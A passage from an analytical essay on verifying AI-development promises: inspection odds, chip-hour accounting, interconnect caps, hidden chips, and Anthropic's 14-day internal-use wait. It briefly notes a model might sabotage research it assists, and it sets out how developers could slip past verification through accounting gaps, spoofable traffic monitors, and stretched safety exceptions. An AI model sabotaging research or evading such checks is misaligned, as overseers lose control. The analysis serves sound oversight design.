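This is about 78% for a 90-day training run and about 21% for a 14-day breach, which is as long as Anthropic has promised to wait before using a new model to improve others. The table gives the figures for other schedules.

| Visits | 14-day breach | 90-day breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, monthly on average, 50% detection | 21% | 78% |
| Random, monthly on average, 90% detection | 34% | 93% |
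| Random, weekly on average, 50% detection | 63% | 99.8% |
| Known dates every 30 days, 50% detection | 0% | 88% |

More frequent visits help much more against short breaches than better visits do. Known dates work slightly better than random ones against a long breach, because a random schedule sometimes leaves a long gap (there is a 5% chance of no visit in 90 days). But visits on known dates never catch a 14-day breach by a party that plans around them, so an inspector worried about both kinds of breach might combine fixed and random visits.

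If the chance of being caught is 21%, the penalty must be at least 3.8 times the gain to make cheating unattractive. If the chance is 78%, a penalty of about 0.3 times the gain is enough.

These figures are probably optimistic, because they depend on the checks being independent and covering every place where the run might happen. If the visits cover only 80% of those places, the 78% falls to 62%.

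Inspectors may also be too late even if they catch the run before it ends. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time". If inspectors have to find the run in its first 30 days to make a difference, their chance of doing so is only 39%. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, instead assume that the inspector's loss grows steadily with each day that a breach goes undetected. This assumption probably suits internal use better, since each further day of use gives the developer a little more benefit.

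But evidence can outlast the breach. The IAEA allows for this with "persistence times", the periods over which inspectors could still detect that something happened. Suppose the computer logs from a 14-day breach survive for another 90 days, and an inspector is as likely to spot the breach in the logs as in progress. The inspectors then have 104 days to find it, and their chance of doing so rises from 21% to 82%. Most of the added discoveries would come after the breach had ended.

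### What a late discovery is still worth

Discovering a breach years later can still have large consequences, although it cannot undo whatever the scientists involved have learned. In a report dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA assessed that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June, about two decades after that programme ended, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Six Security Council resolutions on Iran have since come back into force, according to a September 2026 statement by the EU.

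A regulator that learns of a forbidden training run after it has finished can still fine the AI developer or order it not to deploy the model. Rival developers can consider themselves released from their promises and resume training. This limits how far they fall behind, though it may not help much if the cheat already has a long lead. The prospect of eventual discovery also helps deter future breaches, unless a developer expects an advantage so large that a penalty a year later would hardly matter.

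None of this removes what the developer has gained. Its engineers will remember which ideas worked, and deleting the model leaves intact any successor it helped them build. Deletion is also hard to verify. The weights are a file, and any copy works as well as the original, so a developer that says it has deleted every copy is making another claim of absence. By contrast, the Soviet Union could satisfy the United States by tearing down the radar near Krasnoyarsk, because it could not have kept a hidden copy.

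The chance of discovering a breach late depends on what records it leaves and who holds them. A large training run should leave many records. It uses a lot of electricity and chip time for weeks or months, involves many staff, and usually produces saved copies of the weights. Power suppliers and cloud companies may hold some of the evidence, which the developer can't erase. This makes it possible to account for AI chip use after a run as well as during it.

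A general release leaves a public record that the developer can't withdraw. A restricted deployment leaves contracts, payment records and messages, and the customer also has copies of these.

Nuclear accounting is possible because a store contains less uranium after a state removes some. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the only trace may be a network log that the company later deletes.

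Short internal use of an existing model may be just as hard to reconstruct. It needs no new chips, and the extra computing can go unnoticed among the company's ordinary work. Code the model wrote may survive without any sign of which model wrote it. The best evidence would be a log of requests and answers, which the developer controls and might delete routinely. Monthly random visits would miss a two-week breach of this kind about four times in five, so an outsider's chance of ever finding it depends mostly on whether the developer was required to keep those logs.

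## Not training: accounting for the use of AI chips

A large training run should leave more traces than brief internal use, so a promise not to train should be easier to check. Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a test of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the company's wording. Anthropic put off pretraining by "at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. According to ABC News, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

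In a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale internal research, which would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback.

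A commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. A whistleblower would probably expose a secret pretraining run in December, since a large run involves many staff. But if the pause coincided with a natural gap between runs, there would be no breach to report.

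To confirm that the company gave something up, an outsider would want to see dated plans from before the decision, showing that the run was due to start in November and which chips the company had set aside for it. To confirm that pretraining did not start early, the outsider would need much more:

- a list of every chip that Anthropic owned or rented;
- a record of what each chip did during those weeks;
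- a rule for telling smaller research apart from the start of the big run.

The published passage contains no such rule. The simplest rule would be a limit measured in FLOP. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### A balance sheet for chips

The main technical idea for checking a promise not to train is to replace "no forbidden run took place" with a positive claim, that permitted work accounts for every hour of every chip. Over any period,

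$$\text{total chip-hours} = \text{permitted work} + \text{idle time} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

The developer then has to show that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

The method resembles the uranium-235 balance that inspectors drew up in South Africa, where they could weigh the uranium years after the plant had made it. Chips are harder to account for in one respect, because their use can't be measured afterwards and the evidence has to come from records made at the time.

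The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run behind each snapshot, and inspectors would re-run parts of it to check that it led to those weights. Inspectors would also track chip sales to know which chips existed. Later proposals differ in their details but mostly keep the same steps: find the chips, log what they do, re-run a sample of the logged work or prove that it was done as logged, and search for undeclared chips.

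Large data centres are easier to find than the training runs inside them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that data centres large enough to train leading models cannot be hidden, because they use too much power and take up too much space. Satellite images and monitoring of the electricity grid can both reveal them. A June 2026 Anthropic post, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, was more pessimistic, describing training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both can be right, because a satellite can find the building but can't see the training run inside it, as with the indoor work at Krasnoyarsk.

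### Logging the work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for logging. Each AI company would keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time, who ran the job and, depending on the type of work, the model, code or data. Entries for inference would also record whether the outputs were used to train another model. When one job or AI agent launched another, the log would link them, so an auditor could trace a large project that the company had split into many small jobs.

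The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, estimate how much time its chips were idle, and sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear where false statements carry penalties, such as in a company's financial reports.

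In their example, a company spends about two-thirds of its compute on making AI more capable. Under a slowdown, that falls to about a fifth, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their plan limits a category of work, so it depends heavily on how the company sorts its jobs, and they concede that the category is hard to define. A ban on pretraining above a fixed size needs less judgement, since an auditor mainly adds up the compute behind each model.

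Accounting also matters for promises that don't mention compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the obvious way around nearly any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. For example, a developer might follow safety rules only on the chips it reports.

Anthropic has taken a step towards this kind of accounting. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and said that embedded evaluators would monitor such figures. A breakdown like this could show that the share used for training fell in November and December, but it would not by itself show that none of the remaining training was for the next model.

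### Re-running a sample, or proving it

A log is still only a declaration, and someone has to check whether it is correct. Re-running all the work would take about as many chips as the developer has, but a random sample can be enough. If a share *f* of the log's entries are false and an inspector re-runs *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 3% of the log's entries are false, an inspector who re-runs 100 entries chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however long the log is. The inspector would need to re-run about 1,000 entries for the same chance if only 0.3% were false.

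This assumes that a re-run exposes a false entry, which is not guaranteed. Two clusters can produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation, so either the inspector has to allow small differences or the developer has to make its work strictly repeatable. The re-run also needs a cluster that both sides trust, because the developer won't want its weights and code on a rival's machines. A further problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved, is detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

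Some entries can't be re-run because Dean and Larsen's log leaves out the transcripts of customers whose contracts bar the company from keeping them. For these entries, an auditor could see that the chips were busy and how much text went in and out, but not the text itself.

Cryptography can let a checker verify work without seeing it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. A proof of training shows that a stated procedure and a committed set of data produced the committed weights.

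Generating these proofs has usually taken far more computing than the work itself, so proposals for large models tend to rely on re-running samples of the work or on security features in the chips. A chip with such features can provide evidence of which program it ran, but the checker then has to trust the chip's design and manufacture.

Even a valid proof shows only that a particular computation took place. A developer could prove every job in one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. The proofs are evidence that the developer did not train a forbidden model only if the proved jobs fill nearly all the capacity of the declared chips and there are no other chips. Checking the first condition requires accounting for the use of the declared chips, and checking the second requires searching for undeclared sites.

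### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues group the possible tools into six "layers". They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain and some chips may need replacing |
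| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total chip use, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
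| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Could start soon, but success depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but success depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their usual means | Already exists, but other parties can't easily check the results |

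The three technical layers could provide the most detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research has made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation. They resemble the sources that mattered most in the cases of Biopreparat and Iraq, where defectors told inspectors things the inspectors had not found themselves.

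David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar view of the technical tools in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. The tools would let the data centres turn back on for permitted work. Checking that a data centre is shut down is fairly easy, but a pause that also stopped hospitals, banks and everyone else from using AI would be very expensive.

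### Limiting the links between chips

Limiting how fast a data centre's machines can exchange data is one way to block large training runs while keeping the data centre running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built and tested a small version of such a limit in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

The approach relies on the fact that copies of a model exchange much more data during large training runs than during inference. In a large training run, many copies each process part of the training data and compute corrections to the weights. The copies then have to share those corrections, which are about as numerous as the weights themselves. In inference, each copy answers its own requests and needs to send little data to the others.

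Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much more communication training needs than answering users' requests for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. In training, every machine has to both send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of corrections at each step, which is roughly 260 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering users' requests would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second for the text going in and out. On these rough figures, training needs more than 100,000 times as much communication.

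They tested the idea on two rented machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each machine recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. They ran two ordinary training jobs, on Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral model, and three kinds of inference. They also tried a published training method that needs much less communication, to see whether it would escape detection.

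| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Video generation | Below 1 megabyte a second |

A threshold of 1 megabyte a second separated all the training from all the inference, except for a brief surge when a machine first loaded its model. The low-communication run exchanged about 100 gigabytes in total, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the ordinary version, but its bursts still exceeded the threshold.

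The experiment measured traffic, not speed, so it doesn't show how much a limit would slow training or inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, giving a hundredfold slowdown as an example. As a rough check based on their traffic figures, sending 10 terabytes under that cap would take about 116 days, compared with less than an hour and a half at the transfer rates they recorded, while sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. A cap can therefore slow one training method far more than another, and a limit that works today may need tightening as methods improve.

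The system is cheap, since engineers could install it in a couple of weeks without new hardware, and fairly private, since it records how much data moves but not the content. But this version runs on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". They report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors, which could be harder to tamper with.

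Four chips are also far fewer than a real data centre has. Companies spread a single large model over dozens of chips or more, and they use much of their compute for experiments that may look like neither standard training nor standard inference. The limit doesn't show which model is answering requests, and it doesn't prevent training on a group of chips small enough to fit inside it.

For a pause like Anthropic's, a cap on data exchange would suit the chips that serve customers, because they don't need to exchange large amounts of data. The company could not put the same cap on the chips it uses for smaller research, since some of that research is itself training. It would have to account for those chips in another way, for example by limiting their number and having auditors re-run a sample of their work.

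### What a 3% gap could hide

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice. The fleet then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶. If the developer can account for 97% of this, the remaining 3% is

$$0.03 \times 3.1\times10^{26} \approx 9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

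A 3% gap over one quarter could hide nearly three training runs the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, or almost half of the run for OpenAI's GPT-4. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The gap is also about nine times the 10²⁴ FLOP above which the draft treaty mentioned earlier would ban training.

Small mistakes can create a gap of this size. If a checker believed a fleet achieved 40% of its theoretical speed when it really achieved 41.2%, the fleet would have 3% more compute than the accounts showed. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw as an open problem. Idle chips are another possible source of error. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle. If those chips were secretly working,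 they could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly as many as training GPT-4 took. Power meters would help detect this, since a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company that is trying to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. That may be enough for their purpose, since a company that says it has cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% has clearly slowed down even if the true figure is 26%. But the error is much too large for verifying a ban on any single large training run, because 6% of the fleet's output in the worked example is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

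The gap that a checker can tolerate also depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which is less than many people had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and reported a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In reply, a commenter pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

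The fleet in the example would take only 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with that fleet could finish a run within a six-week pause, or start one in January and finish in February. Outsiders could therefore infer little from the next model's release date about whether the developer had delayed pretraining.

The compute needed for a given ability is also falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a smaller and smaller gap in accounting for the same 100,000 chips would be enough to hide the training of a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

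| Years from now | Compute needed for the same ability | Share of the fleet's output over 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.4% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.15% |

A 3% gap would be large enough after about 16 months. A bigger fleet would reach that point sooner, because 3% of it is more compute.

These figures are rough, and the sixfold rate is the least reliable. Part of the gain comes from ideas that companies keep to themselves, so a developer that cheats might not have all of them. A pause that also slowed research on algorithms should lower the rate, although Anthropic's pause did not try to do this. The table also treats the gap as one usable block of compute. Spare minutes scattered over 100,000 chips would be much harder to use for training than 3,000 chips running continuously.

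Checkers can also learn from how a gap changes over time. Random measurement errors should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel over several months. A shortfall that stays at 3% month after month is more suspicious, although a badly calibrated meter could also cause it. Inspectors faced this problem with the tails at Pelindaba, where the missing uranium turned out to be largely due to careless bookkeeping.

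### Reinforcement learning

A common objection is that rules about pretraining address a shrinking part of the problem. Developers now get many of their gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a limit on network traffic might therefore not stop reinforcement learning, and leave the question to future work.

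Measures based on pretraining have the same blind spot. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Each company would agree not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. A developer would also publish the loss only for models it admits to having, so the figures give no evidence about hidden ones.

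Full chip accounting works better for these attempts, because they use chip-hours whatever their network traffic looks like. Dean and Larsen count them as internal inference and ask whether they help make models more capable. The auditor still has to distinguish attempts that feed into training from ordinary use of the model, such as writing code for staff. The two can look alike from outside, so Dean and Larsen's log records where the outputs go. A developer could falsify that entry, but would then have to keep it consistent with the rest of the log and with what its staff know.

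Restricting only pretraining could also be worthwhile, because reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from, and a ban on new ones limits what it can build on. I would not put much weight on this over a long pause, because existing models are already very capable and a developer could spend the whole period improving them. Anthropic promised only to delay pretraining for six weeks, so reinforcement learning on its existing models would not break the promise, even if it used every chip the delay freed.

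### Chips that nobody has declared

In the example, a hidden 3% of the fleet would be 3,000 chips. If each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would need about 4 megawatts, roughly as much as 3,500 American homes. A load that size would not stand out in a satellite image or a power company's accounts.

The developer would not even have to put the chips in one place, because training methods that need less communication make it possible to spread a run over many small sites. Rahman modelled a well-funded developer using sites below the size at which the draft treaty would require registration, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. In the model, runs above several existing or proposed legal thresholds appeared feasible. If so, it is no longer safe to assume that a large training run needs a large, visible data centre.

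The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to the search for undeclared chips. If a developer spread a run over declared sites, the logs should still account for every chip. Spreading the work out is also wasteful. Rahman finds that the cost rises steeply for the largest runs, partly because model copies trained separately drift apart and some of their work is lost.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose that a run uses 100 hidden sites and each has an independent 2% chance of being found. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

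$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

The real figure could be much lower, since a developer careful enough to hide one site well would probably hide the others well too. Rahman adds that inspectors who found a site with unregistered chips might suspect that it belonged to a larger run but be unable to prove it. They would not have to prove what the chips were for if owning unregistered chips were itself a breach, as the draft treaty's registration requirement would allow for clusters above its limit. The Krasnoyarsk dispute dragged on because there was no rule like that.

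Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, because training a large model needs a lot of both. Other suggestions include tracking chips from the factory, protecting whistleblowers, and searching company accounts for unexplained spending. Rahman's cost estimates imply about $50,000 for each installed H100, so 3,000 would cost about $150 million. A publicly traded company hiding these chips would have to conceal that spending from its auditors and finance staff, or describe it as something else.

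A government has more ways than a private developer to hide its spending, and it can place the chips on military sites. It can threaten anyone who talks, and it can keep most of the staff from learning what the work is for, as the Soviet government did at Biopreparat. A foreign verifier would then depend heavily on its own intelligence services.

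## Not using a model internally: Anthropic's 14-day wait

A promise not to use a model internally is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a developer can break it without a new data centre, a product or a customer.

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal use "internal deployment". They expect companies to keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. The in-house version may also have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get.

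In January 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an early warning about the risks of internal use. Most companies' safety policies then concentrated on testing a model before its public release. That works for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. But before an AI model is released, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it might sabotage the research it is helping with. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to publish their policies for models that the public can't see.

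Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover more than a public or commercial release. A few explicitly included internal use. So the gap was probably due less to the wording than to nobody applying it to internal use. California has since begun to require some reporting. There is precedent in other industries, where regulators already restrict what laboratories do with dangerous germs and new chemicals on their own premises.

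### What Anthropic promised

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic made a promise about internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out the terms:

- The promise covers any new model that advances the frontier, meaning the best that AI can currently do.
- The wait lasts for the first 14 days after the company has trained the model.
- During that time Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
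- Staff can still use it for safety and security work.

A company lawyer could apparently use the new model to draft a contract on the first day, because the promise restricts only one kind of internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. He calls the company's voluntary measures "first steps" that he hopes to formalise over time.

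Amodei also wants a wait written into law, starting at 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could then lengthen substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his reasoning. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involved, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. A wait limits how soon a company can use a new model for AI development work, so regulators don't have to decide how much automation is too much, though they would still have to decide which work the wait covers.

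BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 14-day wait with the longer wait Amodei recommends, and attributed the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

### When the clock starts

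To check the promise, an outsider first needs to know when training ended, but there may be no obvious date. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a checkpoint can be useful long before the last one is saved.

Suppose pretraining ends on 1 March and reinforcement learning continues until 30 April. If the 14-day wait starts on 1 March, it ends on 15 March, before the model has gained many of its abilities. If it starts on 30 April, it ends on 14 May, but researchers could have been using checkpoints throughout April on the grounds that training hadn't finished. A developer could choose either date in good faith, which would let a dishonest one pick whichever suited it afterwards.

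annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post published about three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, has a neat solution. The developer files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. (A hash is a short code that works like the cryptographic commitments described earlier.) Nobody may use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a set number of days after the filing.

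The developer can't backdate the filing, and nobody has to agree on when training ended, because no one may use a checkpoint without a filed hash. Filing late only delays the developer's own use of the model. If an auditor later finds researchers using weights that match no filed hash, that is a breach, whatever the purpose.

A hash doesn't show what a model can do or whether the developer has filed every checkpoint it uses. It also changes completely if anyone alters the weights even slightly. Engineers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, and a compressed copy of a filed model would look like an unknown model. The developer would have to file the copy as well, with a record of how it was made.

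### Which models count

A promise about models that "advance the frontier" needs a measure of the frontier. It also needs a rule for small improvements, or a developer could avoid the wait by making progress in small steps. For example, if the wait applied only to models at least 10% better than the one before on some agreed test, a developer that produced a new version every month, each 3% better than the last, would never have to wait.

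annawang would compare each model with the last one that *completed* a wait. On the same figures, the fourth version would be about 12.6% better than that one, so the wait would apply to it. Under this proposal a whole family of models is covered as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable. A developer that wrongly says a model isn't covered would pay a penalty, even if it only discovers the mistake later. That gives it a reason to test early, although it also makes the choice of test very important.

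A developer could also use its new model's outputs to train a small, fast model, a process called distillation. The small model might score no better overall than last year's model but be much better at, say, speeding up training code. A general test of ability might not detect this. To close this gap, the promise could count any model trained on the new model's outputs as a copy of it during the wait.

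The model's outputs can also be used after the wait ends. Researchers might have the new model write a million worked solutions to programming problems during the 14 days, store them, and start training on them on the fifteenth. If they made the solutions for that purpose, they have surely broken the promise. But the same solutions might come from a safety test of the model's coding ability, and a permanent ban on reusing test results would be hard to justify. A compromise is to label everything the model produces during the wait and require separate approval before training on any of it. An auditor could look for the labeled files in the data of later training runs, so this kind of breach would remain detectable for months.

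Ordinary reinforcement learning is a larger exception. annawang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use, so a model could keep improving through its own attempts at tasks during the 14-day wait. Halting training for that period would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also accumulate better methods to apply when training restarted, which might make the next jump in ability larger.

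### Logging every use

The next step is to record who used the model. Staff and AI agents normally reach a model through software that loads its weights and sends it requests. That software can log the time, the user, the model's hash, the request and the answer. Dean and Larsen's plan for logging chip use already includes the user and the model, and they suggest that the same records could help verify a wait of this kind.

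A log could look complete but omit runs by a researcher who had copied the weights to another cluster. Limiting the places where the weights can be helps. According to Parekh, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Their purpose is security, but they would also leave an auditor with fewer machines to examine. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set tiers of access to their most advanced internal systems according to need, which would also reduce the number of people an auditor had to consider.

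Counting chips is much less useful here than it is for training. Imagine that 100 researchers each secretly ran 20 AI agents on the new model. Suppose that each agent wrote 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that one chip could produce 1,000 tokens a second across all its users. The whole operation would need

$$\frac{100\times20\times50}{1{,}000}=100\ \text{chips}$$

or 0.1% of the 100,000-chip fleet in the earlier example. These are round assumptions, and agents that read a lot of code would need more. But even ten times as many chips would fit comfortably inside a 3% accounting gap.

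Employees are probably a better check. If Anthropic gave all its researchers the new model on the second day, hundreds of them would know that the company had broken a public promise, and any one of them could say so. METR recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers partly to assure the public that developers follow their own policies. Fewer people would know about a breach confined to one small team, though the company would usually gain less from it. That gain may grow as AI agents do more of the research, because a handful of people could then run a project that used to need a whole department.

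### A task that serves both teams

Even with a perfect log, someone has to decide what each use was for. A test harness, for example, is software that sets a model tasks, runs the code it writes in a sealed environment and scores the results. A safety team uses the harness to see whether a model cheats, while a capabilities team uses the same harness to see whether a change in training has made a model better at programming.

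On the third day of the wait, a safety engineer asks the new model to make the test harness run faster. It rewrites a few hundred lines, and the safety tests that took ten hours now take one. The engineer saves the new version in the company's shared code. By the end of the week, the capabilities team is using it to test ten times as many training ideas as before.

The log would show a member of the safety team using the model for a safety task, and every word of that would be true. Whether it was a breach depends on the rule:

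| Rule | Would the task be allowed? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge by the user's aim | Yes | The auditor has to rely on what the engineer says |
| Judge by the likely effect | Probably not | Almost any improvement to shared tools would be a breach |
| Allow it, but keep the new code away from the capabilities team until the wait ends | Yes | Staff have to maintain two versions, and may pass on the idea |
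| Let the model be tested, but not used as a worker | No | Safety staff lose their best tool for two weeks |

Anthropic's promise seems closest to the first rule, because it refers to research "aimed at" more capable models. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how far a party can stretch an exception for defensive work, and an exception for safety work has the same weakness. A company could exploit it without lying, by giving the safety team the jobs that also help everyone else.

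The rule about separate code is easier to check, because the company's records show who copied which version and when. Like the treaty rule that confined early-warning radars to the border, it lets inspectors check location instead of intent. annawang's stricter proposal is close to the last row of the table. If safety testing is the only permitted use, researchers can run experiments on the new model but can't use it to write the software for those experiments. An auditor could apply that rule much more easily, but safety researchers might fall behind because they would be studying a new model with the help of an old one.

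Requiring written approval before each safety project would help under any of these rules. The engineer would have to state the project's purpose and who would receive the results before knowing whether an auditor would check. If the capabilities team later appeared among the users, the auditor could ask why. The auditor would still have to use judgement, but could compare the project with a dated statement.

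Disagreements over the purpose of tasks also make random sampling less reliable. The 95% chance given earlier of catching a log with 3% false entries by sampling 100 of them holds only if the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If 3% of logged tasks are forbidden and the auditor recognises only a third of them, the chance falls to 63%. And if the auditor wrongly objects to 2% of legitimate tasks, an honest developer will face at least one false accusation in about 87% of such audits.

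### How much time the wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, if companies kept to it. The estimate uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37.

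Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, published similar estimates the day before. His are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimate | Milestone | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
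| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The delays are modest because research doesn't stop during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A simplified calculation (not theirs) shows the effect. Let *w* be the length of the wait, and suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does. During the wait, researchers get through only *w*/*s* days' worth of the work they could have done with the new model. As long as the next model takes longer than *w* to develop, each generation loses

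$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. If each new model speeds up research by 25%, a 60-day wait costs 12 days per generation and a 14-day wait costs 2.8. The total can exceed the wait itself only because the loss recurs with every new model. Ten generations would lose 120 days under the longer wait.

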